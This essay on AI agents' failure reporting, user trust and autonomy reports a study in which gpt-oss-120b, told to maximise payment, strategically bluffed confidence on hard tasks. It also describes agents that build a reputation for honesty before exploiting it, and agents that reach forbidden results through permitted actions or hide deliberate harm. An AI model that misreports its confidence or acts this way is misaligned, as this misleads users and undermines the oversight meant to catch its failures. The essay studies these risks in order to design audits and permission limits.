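The enemy in this example wants to hurt his client, but an AI agent could have a motive to mislead its user simply because it gains from being used. Arghal and colleagues, whose model of a rational user supplied the delegation threshold, built their Confidence Game around such an agent. Each of its two rounds has the same steps:

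1. The agent learns whether the task is easy or hard. In the version they tested, it succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones.
2. It reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one sends whichever report it expects to earn more over both rounds.
3. The user delegates the task or does it herself.
4. If she delegates, she pays a fee whether or not the agent succeeds, and she sees the result. If she does the task herself, the agent earns nothing and she learns nothing about how it would have done.
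5. She updates her beliefs about the agent, and the next round begins.

The agent knows whether it is honest or strategic and how able it is. An able agent gets an easy task 80% of the time, and a less able one 20% of the time. The user starts with only a probability for each trait. In dollar terms, the task in the test version is worth $100 and costs her $50 to do herself or $10 to delegate. Her threshold is then 60%, so she would like to delegate every easy task and no hard ones.

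If the agent expects to fail at a task, it can avoid producing evidence against itself by reporting low confidence, because she then does the task herself.

Honest reporting by every agent cannot be an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning. Suppose the user believed that all agents reported honestly. She would take a report of high confidence as proof that the task was easy. If the agent then failed, she would blame bad luck, because 15% of easy tasks fail. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty even if it failed.

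If she instead expects strategic agents to claim high confidence every time, a low report can come only from an honest agent with a hard task. A low report then raises her estimate that the agent is honest from 50% to 100% and lowers her estimate that it is able from 50% to 20%. Her doubts about its ability do not stop her from delegating later, because she will believe its next high report.

A strategic agent can exploit this. If it admits that a task is hard, it gives up one fee, but the user will believe its next claim, whether true or false. If it bluffs, it collects the fee but has an 85% chance of failing, after which the user would think it only 13% likely to be honest and stop delegating. With these numbers, the agent earns more by admitting the task is hard when the next fee is worth more than about 1.18 times the current one.

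But a low report would be no evidence of honesty if every strategic agent also sent one on hard tasks. When future fees matter enough, the formulas that Arghal and colleagues derive imply that, with these starting beliefs, strategic agents bluff on about 65% of hard tasks in equilibrium. A low report then raises the user's belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 74%. She has updated correctly, but about a quarter of the agents that earn this extra trust are strategic.

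People behave similarly. In a laboratory experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2019), leaders recommended joint investments to followers who knew less about the likely returns. Leaders held back some recommendations that might have been profitable for them, which made followers more likely to act on later ones.

Greater trust can also weaken the agent's reason to be careful. Suppose the user thinks the agent is 90% likely to be honest and 90% likely to be capable. If it bluffs and fails, she still thinks it is 75% likely to be honest, and she keeps delegating. Arghal and colleagues show that when the user keeps delegating after such a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it values future fees.

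### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested how a real model would report by putting gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, in the agent's position. They told it whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%, so it could not misreport by mistake. They told it that it was strategic and should maximize its total payment. They varied the user's starting beliefs and the weight on each round, and collected about 4,000 reports.

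The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and 98% of the tasks it had been told it would probably complete. In cases where the theory predicted that an ideal strategic agent would always bluff, the model bluffed only 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

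These rates depend on the prompt. The 56% comes from a version that made the model write down its expected payments before choosing a report. Under four other versions, it bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks.

The researchers also gave the model real mathematics questions without telling it its chance of success. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when they asked outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. Part of the increase came from a drop in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. The reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Of the answers to which the model gave at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% inside it.

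Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much the bluffing in the first test would hurt a user. They expressed her loss as a share of the gains from delegation, meaning how much better off she would be with an honest agent than with none. A user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of those gains. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would lose about 48%, because 71% of the trusting user's loss came from missing information that no user could recover.

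Knowing the bluffing rate helps little. Suppose, for example, that a strategic agent receives 100 easy and 100 hard tasks and, as the model did, claims high confidence on 98 of the easy tasks and 56 of the hard ones.

| | Compared with having no agent |
|---|---|
| Honest agent: 100 easy tasks delegated, each saving $25 | +$2,500 |
| Strategic agent, user believes it: 98 easy tasks saving $25 each, 56 hard tasks losing $45 each | −$70 |
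| Strategic agent, user knows its bluffing rate: nothing delegated | $0 |

The user who knows the rate calculates that only 59.5% of tasks with high reports will succeed, just under her threshold, so she does all the tasks herself. This saves her $70, but she cannot recover the $2,500 because the reports do not show which 56 of the 154 tasks are hard.

A more capable agent reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. If every agent were strategic, a user who believed their reports would be worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents were able. Even if all were able, she would lose 36% of the gains.

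The 68% is less firmly established than the 56%. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, which accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. They also applied an able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents, which bluffed about 11 points less in a separate test. The user was a formula rather than a person. Because the researchers instructed the model to maximize its pay and told it that its reports need not be true, the experiment shows how it misreports when given a reason to, but not how often it would in ordinary work.

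### Training and business incentives that resemble the game

The agent in the game gains from being used, whether or not it succeeds. Few real agents receive anything like a fee, so the results apply to a real agent only if training or instructions give it a similar motive.

Arghal and colleagues cite research that found manipulation, deception and sycophancy in models tuned on human feedback, where developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. This training resembles the game if raters prefer confident answers before they know whether the answers are right. However, if each rating stands alone, the model has no reputation to build, so it is closest to an agent that cares only about the current fee. The likely result is then overconfidence, rather than a long period of honesty followed by a well-timed lie.

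Training on verified results, such as whether code passes its tests, is less like the game because a model gains nothing by taking on a task and failing. It can still discourage abstention for the reason Kalai and colleagues give, which is that even a guess has a better chance of succeeding than a refusal.

Training can also reward accurate confidence directly. Suppose a developer penalizes a model by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome. On a task with a 15% chance of success, stating 15% brings an average penalty of about 0.13 and stating 85% brings about 0.62, so the accurate report scores better by 0.49. But if the model also received a bonus of more than 0.49 whenever a user delegated to it because of a high report, the false report would score better again. OpenAI's confessions method avoids this conflict by rewarding the confession only for its honesty,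 at least as long as nothing else rewards a clean record.

The kind of training most similar to the game would reward a model when users return and give it larger jobs. That would give the model an incentive to protect its reputation and, eventually, to exploit the trust it had earned.

Business incentives vary in the same way. Much like the agent in the game, a company that charges per task or by computing use earns more when users delegate more, even if the work fails. With a flat subscription, an extra task uses computing power and brings in no money, so the company gains from trust mainly through renewals. Charging only for successful work weakens the incentive to take on tasks that will probably fail, but doesn't remove it. An agent with a 15% chance of success still expects to earn more by accepting the task than by declining it. In a single round, declining would be better for the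 agent only if each failure also cost it more than about 18% of the fee.

A company's incentives affect an agent's reports only through choices such as how it trains and instructs the agent. Changing the prompt is easy, and in the experiment that alone raised the estimated loss from 68% to as much as 85% of the gains. Arghal and colleagues note that a provider could make such changes in instructions that users never read.

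Companies also have a reason to keep reports honest, since they could lose many customers over one exposed deception. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) studies how far the prospect of future credibility can sustain credibility today. A company that expects to be in business for decades has more to lose than an agent with one round left. But the risk of losing customers only discourages lies that customers can recognize, and in the game a failed bluff looks much like an honest agent's bad luck.

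### Why a record on small tasks says less about large ones

If an agent might gain from being trusted, its record of honest reports is weaker evidence about high-stakes tasks than about the kind of tasks in that record. Suppose a programmer has checked 200 of her agent's reports on small bug fixes, and all were honest. Before checking them, she thought there was a 10% chance that the agent was an opportunist, honest only when honesty benefits it. If an opportunist would lie in 1% of such reports, it would have only a 13% chance of producing this record, and her estimate should fall to 1.5%. But if an opportunist would never risk a lie over a small fix, her estimate should stay at 10%. Either way, she has good reason to believe the next report on a small fix, but much less reason to believe one on a database migration, where an opportunist might benefit from lying.

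The evidence that language models behave like this is only indirect. Arghal and colleagues varied how much the current round counted toward the model's total payment, but not the size of the tasks. When the user was prepared to act on a high report, the model's bluffing rate changed little while the current round's share was between 5% and 45%, but rose by about 12 to 16 percentage points when the share reached 65%. The model therefore lied more when the current round counted for more than the future, as the enemy does in the two-round example.

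Small tasks can also distort the reports of a well-meaning agent. In a model by Morris, an adviser who cares only about his client's welfare may lie about a minor matter, because the truth would make him look biased and she would then ignore his advice on something important. He can tell the truth if the matter at hand is important enough. An agent that wanted to keep its user's trust for her own good might likewise decline small tasks it could do, to look careful. She then couldn't judge from those tasks how well it knows its limits, because its record would reflect how it manages its reputation.

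This reason for doubt disappears if nothing in an agent's training or instructions rewards it for being trusted. Its record on small tasks is then evidence about large ones to the extent that they are similar, with the usual uncertainty about unfamiliar work. But users can rarely inspect how a company trains its agent, so a programmer may not know whether hers is rewarded for being trusted.

She would not notice concealed failures on large tasks from her reporting statistics either. Suppose her agent does 1,000 tasks a month, of which 20 are large, and fails on 10% of each kind. An unreported failure costs $100 on a small task and $10,000 on a large one. If the agent reports 95% of its failures on each kind, the unreported ones cost about $1,490 a month on average. If it keeps that rate on small tasks but conceals every failure on large ones, its overall reporting rate falls only to 93%,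 while the monthly cost rises to about $20,500.

To find out, she would have to check the large tasks themselves. She would need to see 29 reported failures to be 95% confident that the miss rate on large tasks is below 10%, which would take more than 14 months at two large failures a month.

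## Weighing the added autonomy against the better oversight

Premise 4 holds that the added exposure does more harm than the honest reports prevent. Whether that is true depends on how much more work people delegate, how often that work fails, and how bad the failures are that no report reveals. A simple formula puts these on one scale. Suppose nobody checks the agent's work, and the user repairs every reported failure before it does any damage. The harm that goes unnoticed is then:

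Unnoticed harm = N × (f × m + q × S)

N is the number of delegated tasks, f is the share that fail in an ordinary way, and m is the miss rate. Each unreported ordinary failure counts as one unit of harm. q is the chance that a task ends in a severe failure that honest reporting cannot reveal, such as when an agent deletes customer records it mistook for test data. S is the harm from one such failure, in the same units.

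### How much growth cancels the gain

Suppose an agent fails on 10% of its tasks, and its developer raises the share of failures it reports from 50% to 95%. Ordinary unnoticed harm falls from 0.05 to 0.005 units per task. If there were no other harm, people would have to give the agent more than ten times as much work before total harm exceeded its old level.

If one severe failure per 100,000 tasks also causes 1,000 units of harm, it adds an average of 0.01 units per task, both before and after the improvement.

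| Harm from one severe failure | Unnoticed harm per task, 50% reported | Unnoticed harm per task, 95% reported | Break-even growth in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None occur | 0.050 | 0.005 | 10-fold |
| 1,000 units | 0.060 | 0.015 | 4-fold |
| 10,000 units | 0.150 | 0.105 | 1.4-fold |
| 100,000 units | 1.050 | 1.005 | 1.04-fold |

In the second row, severe failures cause a sixth of the harm at first, but two-thirds of the remaining harm once reporting improves. In the last row, 5% more work is enough to cancel the gain.

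A user cannot tell from her own records which row she is in. At a rate of one severe failure in 100,000 tasks, a programmer who delegates 1,000 tasks a month would meet one about every eight years. To be 95% confident that the rate was below that, she would need about 300,000 tasks without a severe failure, which would take 25 years. A company with millions of runs could estimate the rate sooner, but only if somebody discovers the failures.

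Greater competence lowers the break-even point if it removes only ordinary failures. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of its tasks, while severe failures remain as common and each does 1,000 units of harm. The break-even growth is then 1.4-fold instead of fourfold, because the agent has fewer failures to report. If competence reduces both kinds of failure equally, the break-even point does not change.

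These figures assume that the new tasks resemble the old ones. A programmer who trusts her agent more may instead give it jobs she used to keep for herself, such as work on the live database. Better reporting saves 0.045 units on each original task, and fewer added tasks are needed to cancel that saving if they are riskier.

| Severe failures on the new tasks | Break-even growth at 1,000 units each | Break-even growth at 10,000 units each |
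|---|---|---|
| As common as on the old tasks | 4.0-fold | 1.43-fold |
| 5 times as common | 1.8-fold | 1.09-fold |
| 10 times as common | 1.4-fold | 1.04-fold |

Worse reporting on unfamiliar work has a similar effect. If the agent reports only half of its ordinary failures on the new tasks, the fourfold figure drops to 1.75-fold even though severe failures are no more common.

New permissions can also widen autonomy without adding tasks, and they make severe failures more likely or more damaging. The severe term could grow 5.5-fold at 1,000 units before it cancelled the gain, but only 1.45-fold at 10,000 units.

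For scale, experienced Claude Code users auto-approved about twice the share of their sessions that new users did. Doubling the amount of unsupervised work would be well within the limit in one of these cases and well over it in the other. Honest reports can account for only part of such an increase.

### What drivers did with safer cars

Road safety researchers have studied a similar problem for half a century. Hedlund (2000) described risk compensation as the theory that people "use up" added safety by taking more risks. The most famous claim of this kind is in Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). US rules of the 1960s required seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced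 total deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

Peltzman's reasoning resembles the reasoning behind the delegation threshold. A safer car lowers the risk of driving fast, so a rational driver drives faster. Better failure reports similarly lower the risk of delegating. Vrolix (2006) points out in a review of this research, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, that the theory does not predict how large the offset will be.

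Several later studies found a small offset or none. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) concluded from time-series data that drivers did offset some of the gain, but that the engineering benefits were much larger. When Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, the offset almost disappeared. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to estimate that the rules had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which casts doubt on the claim that the rules shifted harm to pedestrians.

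Research on seat belt laws is similarly mixed. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that belt use reduced deaths by less than the official estimate, but they found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by taking more risks. With 22 more years of data, Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, associate the stricter laws, which let police stop a car for a seat belt violation alone, with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. But in Harvey and Durbin's study of Britain's 1983 law, as described by Vrolix, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin left open other explanations.

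Most of these studies compare whole states or countries, so they cannot show who acquired the safer cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996 in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. About 270 of them switched to a car with an airbag, and about 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have both. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers infer that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips.

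That inference is weaker than it looks. The study did not measure speed, and its sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Also, because airbags don't prevent crashes, drivers who fully offset the protection should have crashed more often, but the study found no significant increase.

The study's point about who buys safer cars does apply to agents. If careful programmers choose agents that report failures frankly, a comparison of users would credit the agents with the effects of their users' care. Following the same people before and after they switch agents would be better, though a clear answer may still be hard to get. In a later paper, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston argue that road safety research in general has fundamental problems of method.

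The traffic evidence suggests that a complete offset is generally unlikely, and premise 4 requires more than that. But a driver with better brakes can drive only a little faster, while a programmer can give her agent ten times as much work within a week. Doubling the agent's work offsets a third of the gain from better reporting if a severe failure counts as 1,000 units, but the added harm is more than twice the gain if it counts as 10,000.

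### When people offset a safety gain

Hedlund proposed four conditions that make people more likely to compensate for a safety measure. Vrolix summarizes them as visibility, effect, motivation and control. People have to notice the measure, it has to change how they feel or how they do the task, they have to want something that riskier behavior would bring, and they have to be free to change their behavior.

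Visibility is high for agents because the programmer reads the failure reports every morning. Motivation is also strong, since delegating saves her time and approval prompts bore her. Control depends on where she works. On her own computer, she can turn on auto-approval in seconds. An employer that fixes the agent's permissions gives her less freedom, though she can still stop reading the agent's commands.

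The effect on her sense of risk is the most uncertain, because an admission of failure can lower trust as well as raise it. If the reports make her think the agent is bad at its job, she gains no sense of safety that would lead her to take more risks. Three of the four conditions therefore hold for many individual users, and the remaining one depends on premise 1.

Vrolix also cites several studies in which drivers compensated more for devices that prevent accidents, such as antilock brakes, than for those that make accidents less severe, such as airbags. One explanation is that a driver notices better brakes every time she slows down but rarely gets any feedback from an airbag. Failure reports, like airbags, limit the damage after something has gone wrong. But they also give feedback every day, so this reason for expecting less compensation does not apply to them.

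Klebelsberg's work, which Vrolix also reviews, explains how users could overshoot the break-even point without meaning to. He distinguished objective safety from subjective safety, or how safe people feel. His model predicts that a measure does harm when it raises subjective safety more than objective safety.

Suppose the programmer judges her agent by the unreported ordinary failures that come to light later. After reporting improves, she finds a tenth as many per task and feels ten times as safe. If she then delegates ten times as much, she sees as many of these failures as before and thinks her risk is unchanged, but total unnoticed harm has risen 2.5-fold if a severe failure does 1,000 units of harm, and sevenfold if it does 10,000.

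This example assumes she keeps her perceived risk constant, as a theory by the psychologist Gerald Wilde predicts. Critics object that Wilde did not explain how people set the level of risk they accept or how researchers could measure it. The example therefore shows what could go wrong if users judge an agent only by its common failures, but does not predict how much they will delegate.

### Safety research that makes AI more useful

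AI researchers have had the same dispute about their own work, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems.

He argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so they should have added little to its progress by accident. He also argued that training models to copy good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He thought holding back had drawbacks too. If AI systems seem less capable than they are, progress may be slower at first but more abrupt later, when people realize their mistake. Researchers also cannot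 easily study the harder problems until they have built and tested the basic solutions.

A commenter replied that ChatGPT probably had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to a convenient chat interface, easy access and earlier progress that the public had not noticed. They disagreed less once they compared definitions. The commenter had put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward human-level AI by one to four weeks. The commenter still thought the money would do several times more to hasten such systems than typical AI investment, and saw a small chance that competition between companies would make the effect much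 larger.

These are guesses by informed people, and the disagreement was partly about whether RLHF had removed a bottleneck to selling AI. The same question applies to honest reporting. Reliability was the biggest challenge for the developers Pan and colleagues studied, but by reliability they meant avoiding failures, not admitting them.

Others argue that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and for what. An obedient coding agent can help someone build a dangerous AI system, and so can a truthful one, because its answers are more useful. On this view, researchers need a social model, an account of how people and companies will apply their results, before they can call the work safe. The weak conclusion of the argument about honest agents is a special case of this view, since it requires researchers to predict how supervisors will respond.

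An advance can still be helpful on average without being helpful in every case. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is a much greater danger than misuse has good reason to work on obedience, even if some people will misuse obedient AI. The need for a social model is therefore a reason to estimate both effects, but it doesn't show which is larger.

Krueger argues for pessimism in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He describes a "ditch of danger", much like Guest and colleagues' dangerous valley, where a system is already profitable but not yet trustworthy. He imagines earning a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but the person deciding has only a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Honest reporting could move an agent into the ditch by making it just useful enough to deploy,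 or it could help the agent get past the ditch. Which happens depends on how trustworthy the agent was to begin with and how much severe risk remains.

### What would have happened without the honest reports

Competence and competition would lead people to give agents more autonomy even if the agents' reports never improved. The harm from an honest agent therefore has to be compared with the harm from the less honest agent that people would otherwise have used at the same time.

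Suppose use would triple over two years with an agent that reports half of its failures, but grows sixfold with one that reports 95%.

| Harm from one severe failure | Today | In two years, less honest agent | In two years, honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 units | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The figures show total unnoticed harm divided by the number of tasks delegated today. In the first row, harm rises by half as the honest agent spreads, so its critics could point to a worsening record. But harm would have been twice as high without it. Use would have tripled anyway, and honest reporting only doubled that, to six times today's level. It would have had to quadruple use to reach the break-even point, where the added use cancels the benefit of better oversight. In the second row, the break-even point is only a 1.4-fold increase, so the same doubling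 means that honest reporting increases unnoticed harm.

Competitors also affect whether limiting an agent reduces harm. Suppose users want to give an honest agent 500 tasks, but its developer limits it to 100 for safety. Some of the other 400 will go to a competitor's agent that reports only half of its failures. If a severe failure causes 1,000 units of harm, the limit reduces total harm only if fewer than 25% of those 400 tasks go to the competitor. At 10,000 units, that threshold rises to 70%. A developer's case for restraint is therefore strongest when severe failures are very harmful or when few users would switch.

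The same reasoning can also reduce the credit due to honest reporting. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters. For honest agents, a consistent estimate would count both the better reports and the extra delegation only over the months or years by which a piece of research brings those reports forward. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the added autonomy as inevitable while claiming full credit for the reports.

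Peltzman makes a similar adjustment in his abstract. Besides drivers' response to the rules, he accounts for the safety that car buyers would have demanded without them, which also reduces the benefit he can credit to the rules.

### What the extra work is worth

The break-even point compares only harms. People delegate because they gain something by it, and a rise in total harm can be worth accepting if the gains are large enough.

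Suppose one unit of harm is $100, and each delegated task saves its user $10 of work after she has dealt with any reported failures. If a severe failure costs 1,000 units, or $100,000, the honest agent causes an average of $1.50 of unnoticed harm per task, so each extra task is worth $8.50. If use grows tenfold, well past the fourfold break-even point, unnoticed harm rises by $9 for every original task, but the nine extra tasks save $90. Keeping use below the break-even point would give up most of that gain.

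If a severe failure costs $1 million, the average harm is $10.50 per task and each extra task loses 50 cents. The programmer will still want to delegate if her employer's customers bear the harm, so her choice to delegate isn't evidence that the extra work is worth doing.

The formula also leaves out the mistakes people make in work they don't delegate. Including them would make delegation look better, especially for tasks people do badly or never get to. But the adjustment is smaller where an agent can repeat one error across many users before anyone notices.

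### Erratic and deliberate failures

The analysis so far assumes that honest reporting has no effect on severe failures. That is too pessimistic if those failures are erratic. An agent that occasionally runs a destructive command by accident may notice and report its mistake, and it can decline a task if it can tell beforehand that the task is likely to go wrong. But an agent that causes harm deliberately has a reason to conceal it.

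Suppose that severe failures cause 0.1 units of unnoticed harm per task before reporting improves, and that honest reporting cuts the erratic part of that harm to a tenth, as it does for ordinary failures, but leaves the deliberate part unchanged.

| Share of severe harm from deliberate failures | Unnoticed harm per task after reporting improves | Break-even growth in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.015 | 10-fold |
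| 20% | 0.033 | 4.5-fold |
| 50% | 0.060 | 2.5-fold |
| 100% | 0.105 | 1.4-fold |

Much of the disagreement over premise 4 is about which row of the table is right. Someone who expects AI accidents to look like industrial accidents, as Hägele and colleagues do, can accept a large expansion of use in return for honest reports, but someone who mainly fears an agent with hidden aims has little reason to accept even a doubling of use.

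The share in the table refers to harm, so estimating it by counting incidents could mislead. If one in five severe failures is deliberate, and each deliberate failure does ten times as much damage as an erratic one, deliberate failures cause 71% of the severe harm, and the break-even growth is 1.9-fold.

Some erratic failures count with the deliberate ones in this calculation, because the agent does not recognize its mistake or, like Replit's agent, reports it too late to prevent the harm. But an agent may also act deliberately and say so, as the OpenAI model did when it disguised an access credential.

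Harm from deliberate failures may also grow faster than the number of tasks, because an agent waiting for a valuable opportunity finds more and better ones as its permissions widen. If doubling the agent's use doubled both the number of harmful opportunities and the average damage from each, severe harm would quadruple. If all severe harm were deliberate, the break-even growth in use would then fall from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold. An agent could achieve this growth by honestly reporting every small failure to protect its reputation.

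Honesty training could help even here, because it might make agents less inclined to cause deliberate harm as well as more willing to report accidents. If people doubled their use of the agent in the last row, the training would have to reduce deliberate harm per task by 30% to break even. If they used it five times as much, the reduction would have to be 75%. Better reporting is poor evidence of such a reduction, as OpenAI's experiment with a weak grader showed.

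## How to keep trust from widening autonomy by default

Nobody decided how much autonomy the programmer's agent should have. She turned on auto-approval to avoid the approval prompts and never turned it off, and she stopped checking runs that reported success because she rarely found a problem. Honest reports make both steps easier. What Premise 2 describes becomes a decision when someone has to specify which tasks a new permission covers, what evidence supports it and when it ends.

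### Separate permissions for separate tasks

If the programmer grants permissions by class of task, a good record in one class doesn't loosen the limits on another. The students who trusted an agent with their schedules but not with their email already thought this way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine work that is low in stakes and easy to reverse, and permissions that adjust to the risk in fields such as healthcare. For the coding agent, the scheme might look like this:

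| Class of task | At first | The most a good record can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code and running tests | No approval | No approval |
| Editing a separate copy of the code | Approval of each batch of changes | No approval, with random audits |
| Installing software | Approval each time | No approval for packages on a fixed list |
| Deleting live records or emailing customers | Approval each time | Approval each time |

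The last row sets a fixed limit on autonomy. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) observes that governance frameworks commonly give an agent more autonomy as its performance improves, and that they set no limit unless their highest level stops short of full authority. Autonomy over irreversible actions needs a limit because the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any record the programmer could collect.

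This ceiling may take little of her time. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, she would see eight prompts per 1,000 actions. She might read eight prompts more carefully than a thousand, though that needs testing. She can also make some actions reversible, for example by having the database keep deleted records for 30 days.

Companies can run agents under such limits. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues let its agent read the live system but not change it. However, an agent may reach a forbidden result through a permitted action. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that emails a person and persuades them to do something the agent isn't allowed to do. They recommend network controls that confine an agent to monitored channels, though they doubt that current sandboxes can contain very capable agents. Withholding the database password is also safer than forbidding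 the word "delete", because a harmless-looking script can contain any command. The classes can also be too broad. For example, "editing code" covers both correcting a spelling mistake and changing how the shop charges its customers.

### Permissions that expire

Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorizes them, so that none runs longer than intended. The programmer could apply the same idea to permissions. She could let the agent edit code without approval for 90 days, after which it would go back to asking unless she renewed the permission. With a permanent setting, the agent would keep that autonomy even if she never reviewed it.

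A permission may also need to end early. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* asks whether an authorization is still valid after the agent's model, memory or surrounding software changes. If the developer replaces the model, 200 honest reports from the old model are only indirect evidence about the new one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about single tasks, where the conditions that justified a permission may change while the agent works. To handle such changes, *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for continuous checks and automatic revocation.

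Renewals can become as mechanical as approvals. If twelve permissions come up for renewal every quarter, a person has about one decision a week and can consider each carefully. If all twelve came up every day, she would soon approve them without thinking. A better rule would let a permission lapse unless fresh evidence, such as a recent audit, supported renewing it.

Expiry can also interrupt an agent halfway through a job. Shavit and colleagues describe an assistant that stops after sending two of five meeting invitations. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, in this case a message telling the two recipients that the meeting may not happen. A fallback for a half-finished database migration would be much harder to prepare.

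### What it costs to audit silent runs

An audit of silent runs looks for failures in runs where the agent reported none. The auditor picks runs at random and checks them against evidence the agent didn't produce, such as by using the repaired feature or comparing the database with a backup. According to *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, a record from the agent's own session can support a judgment about its reliability, but some security claims also need outside evidence, such as an independent audit or a test the agent cannot run on itself.

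To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, the auditor needs n failures, all of them reported, where:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The auditor has to find these failures independently. Otherwise the sample would contain only failures the agent had reported, and the agent's miss rate would appear to be zero.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed, all reported | Audited runs if 10% fail | Audited runs if 1% fail |
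|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 | 299,500 |

If the agent fails on 10% of runs, showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 3,000 audited runs for each class of task. At 20 minutes per run, that is about 1,000 hours. The runs with reported failures need less searching, but they are only a tenth of the total.

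Even 299 failures are enough only if the auditor finds every silent failure and the agent reports all 299. If the auditor finds only 80% of silent failures, the requirement rises to 373. If the auditor is perfect but one failure went unreported, it rises to 473. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still have only a 22% chance of reporting all 299 failures.

An audit that takes less work can measure how often silent runs fail, instead of the miss rate. If the auditor checks 299 silent runs and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of silent runs fail. For an agent that fails on 10% of its runs, that still allows a miss rate of about 9%. But the programmer may most need to know the rate of silent failures per run, because it determines how much ordinary harm goes unnoticed.

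Mitchell and colleagues suggest also gathering evidence by giving the agent tasks it cannot complete, such as summarizing a deliberately deleted file. Three hundred such runs would produce 300 failures. But they would mostly test whether the agent reports obvious obstacles, and an agent that admits a file is missing may still not notice that it has misread an instruction.

Detecting a decline in reporting takes much less checking than proving a low miss rate. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of its runs, and the share of failures it reports falls from 95% to 50% because its work has changed. If an auditor checks 56 runs a month in which the agent reported no failure, she has an 80% chance of finding at least two failures after the decline, but only a 4% chance if reporting has stayed at 95%. It would be reasonable to bring back full review after two such failures in a month.

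A programmer who delegates 1,000 tasks of one class a month would need three months to finish the 3,000-run audit, and the model might change before then. An AI company or an outside auditor could pool runs from many customers and finish much sooner. But pooled results may not apply to her tasks, and a company that audits its own agent gains from a good result.

### Stricter requirements for greater autonomy

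Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, because people review less of a more autonomous agent's work and so have less chance to catch its errors.

This can require many more audited runs. In the earlier example, the agent reported 95% of its failures, and one failure per 1,000 runs still got past the reviewer. To match that without the reviewer, the agent would need a miss rate of 1%, which takes about five times as many audited runs to demonstrate. If the programmer also gave the agent ten times as much work and wanted no increase in the total number of unnoticed failures, the miss rate would have to be 0.1%, which would take about 30,000 audited runs to demonstrate.

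Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sealed pilot to real work. They also recommend repeating the tests periodically, since an agent's reliability can decline as the databases and other software around it change. But they warn that developers can optimize for the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that organizations may treat a passing score as enough reason to deploy. Passing the test would then widen an agent's autonomy by default, much as trust does now.

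### Support for the people who review

In the same example, only five of 905 silent runs failed (one in 181), so a reviewer has little to find. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and suggest a break, a change of duties or more training if she misses too many. Twenty planted errors would raise the frequency to about one in 37, giving her practice at finding faults and her employer a measure of her attention.

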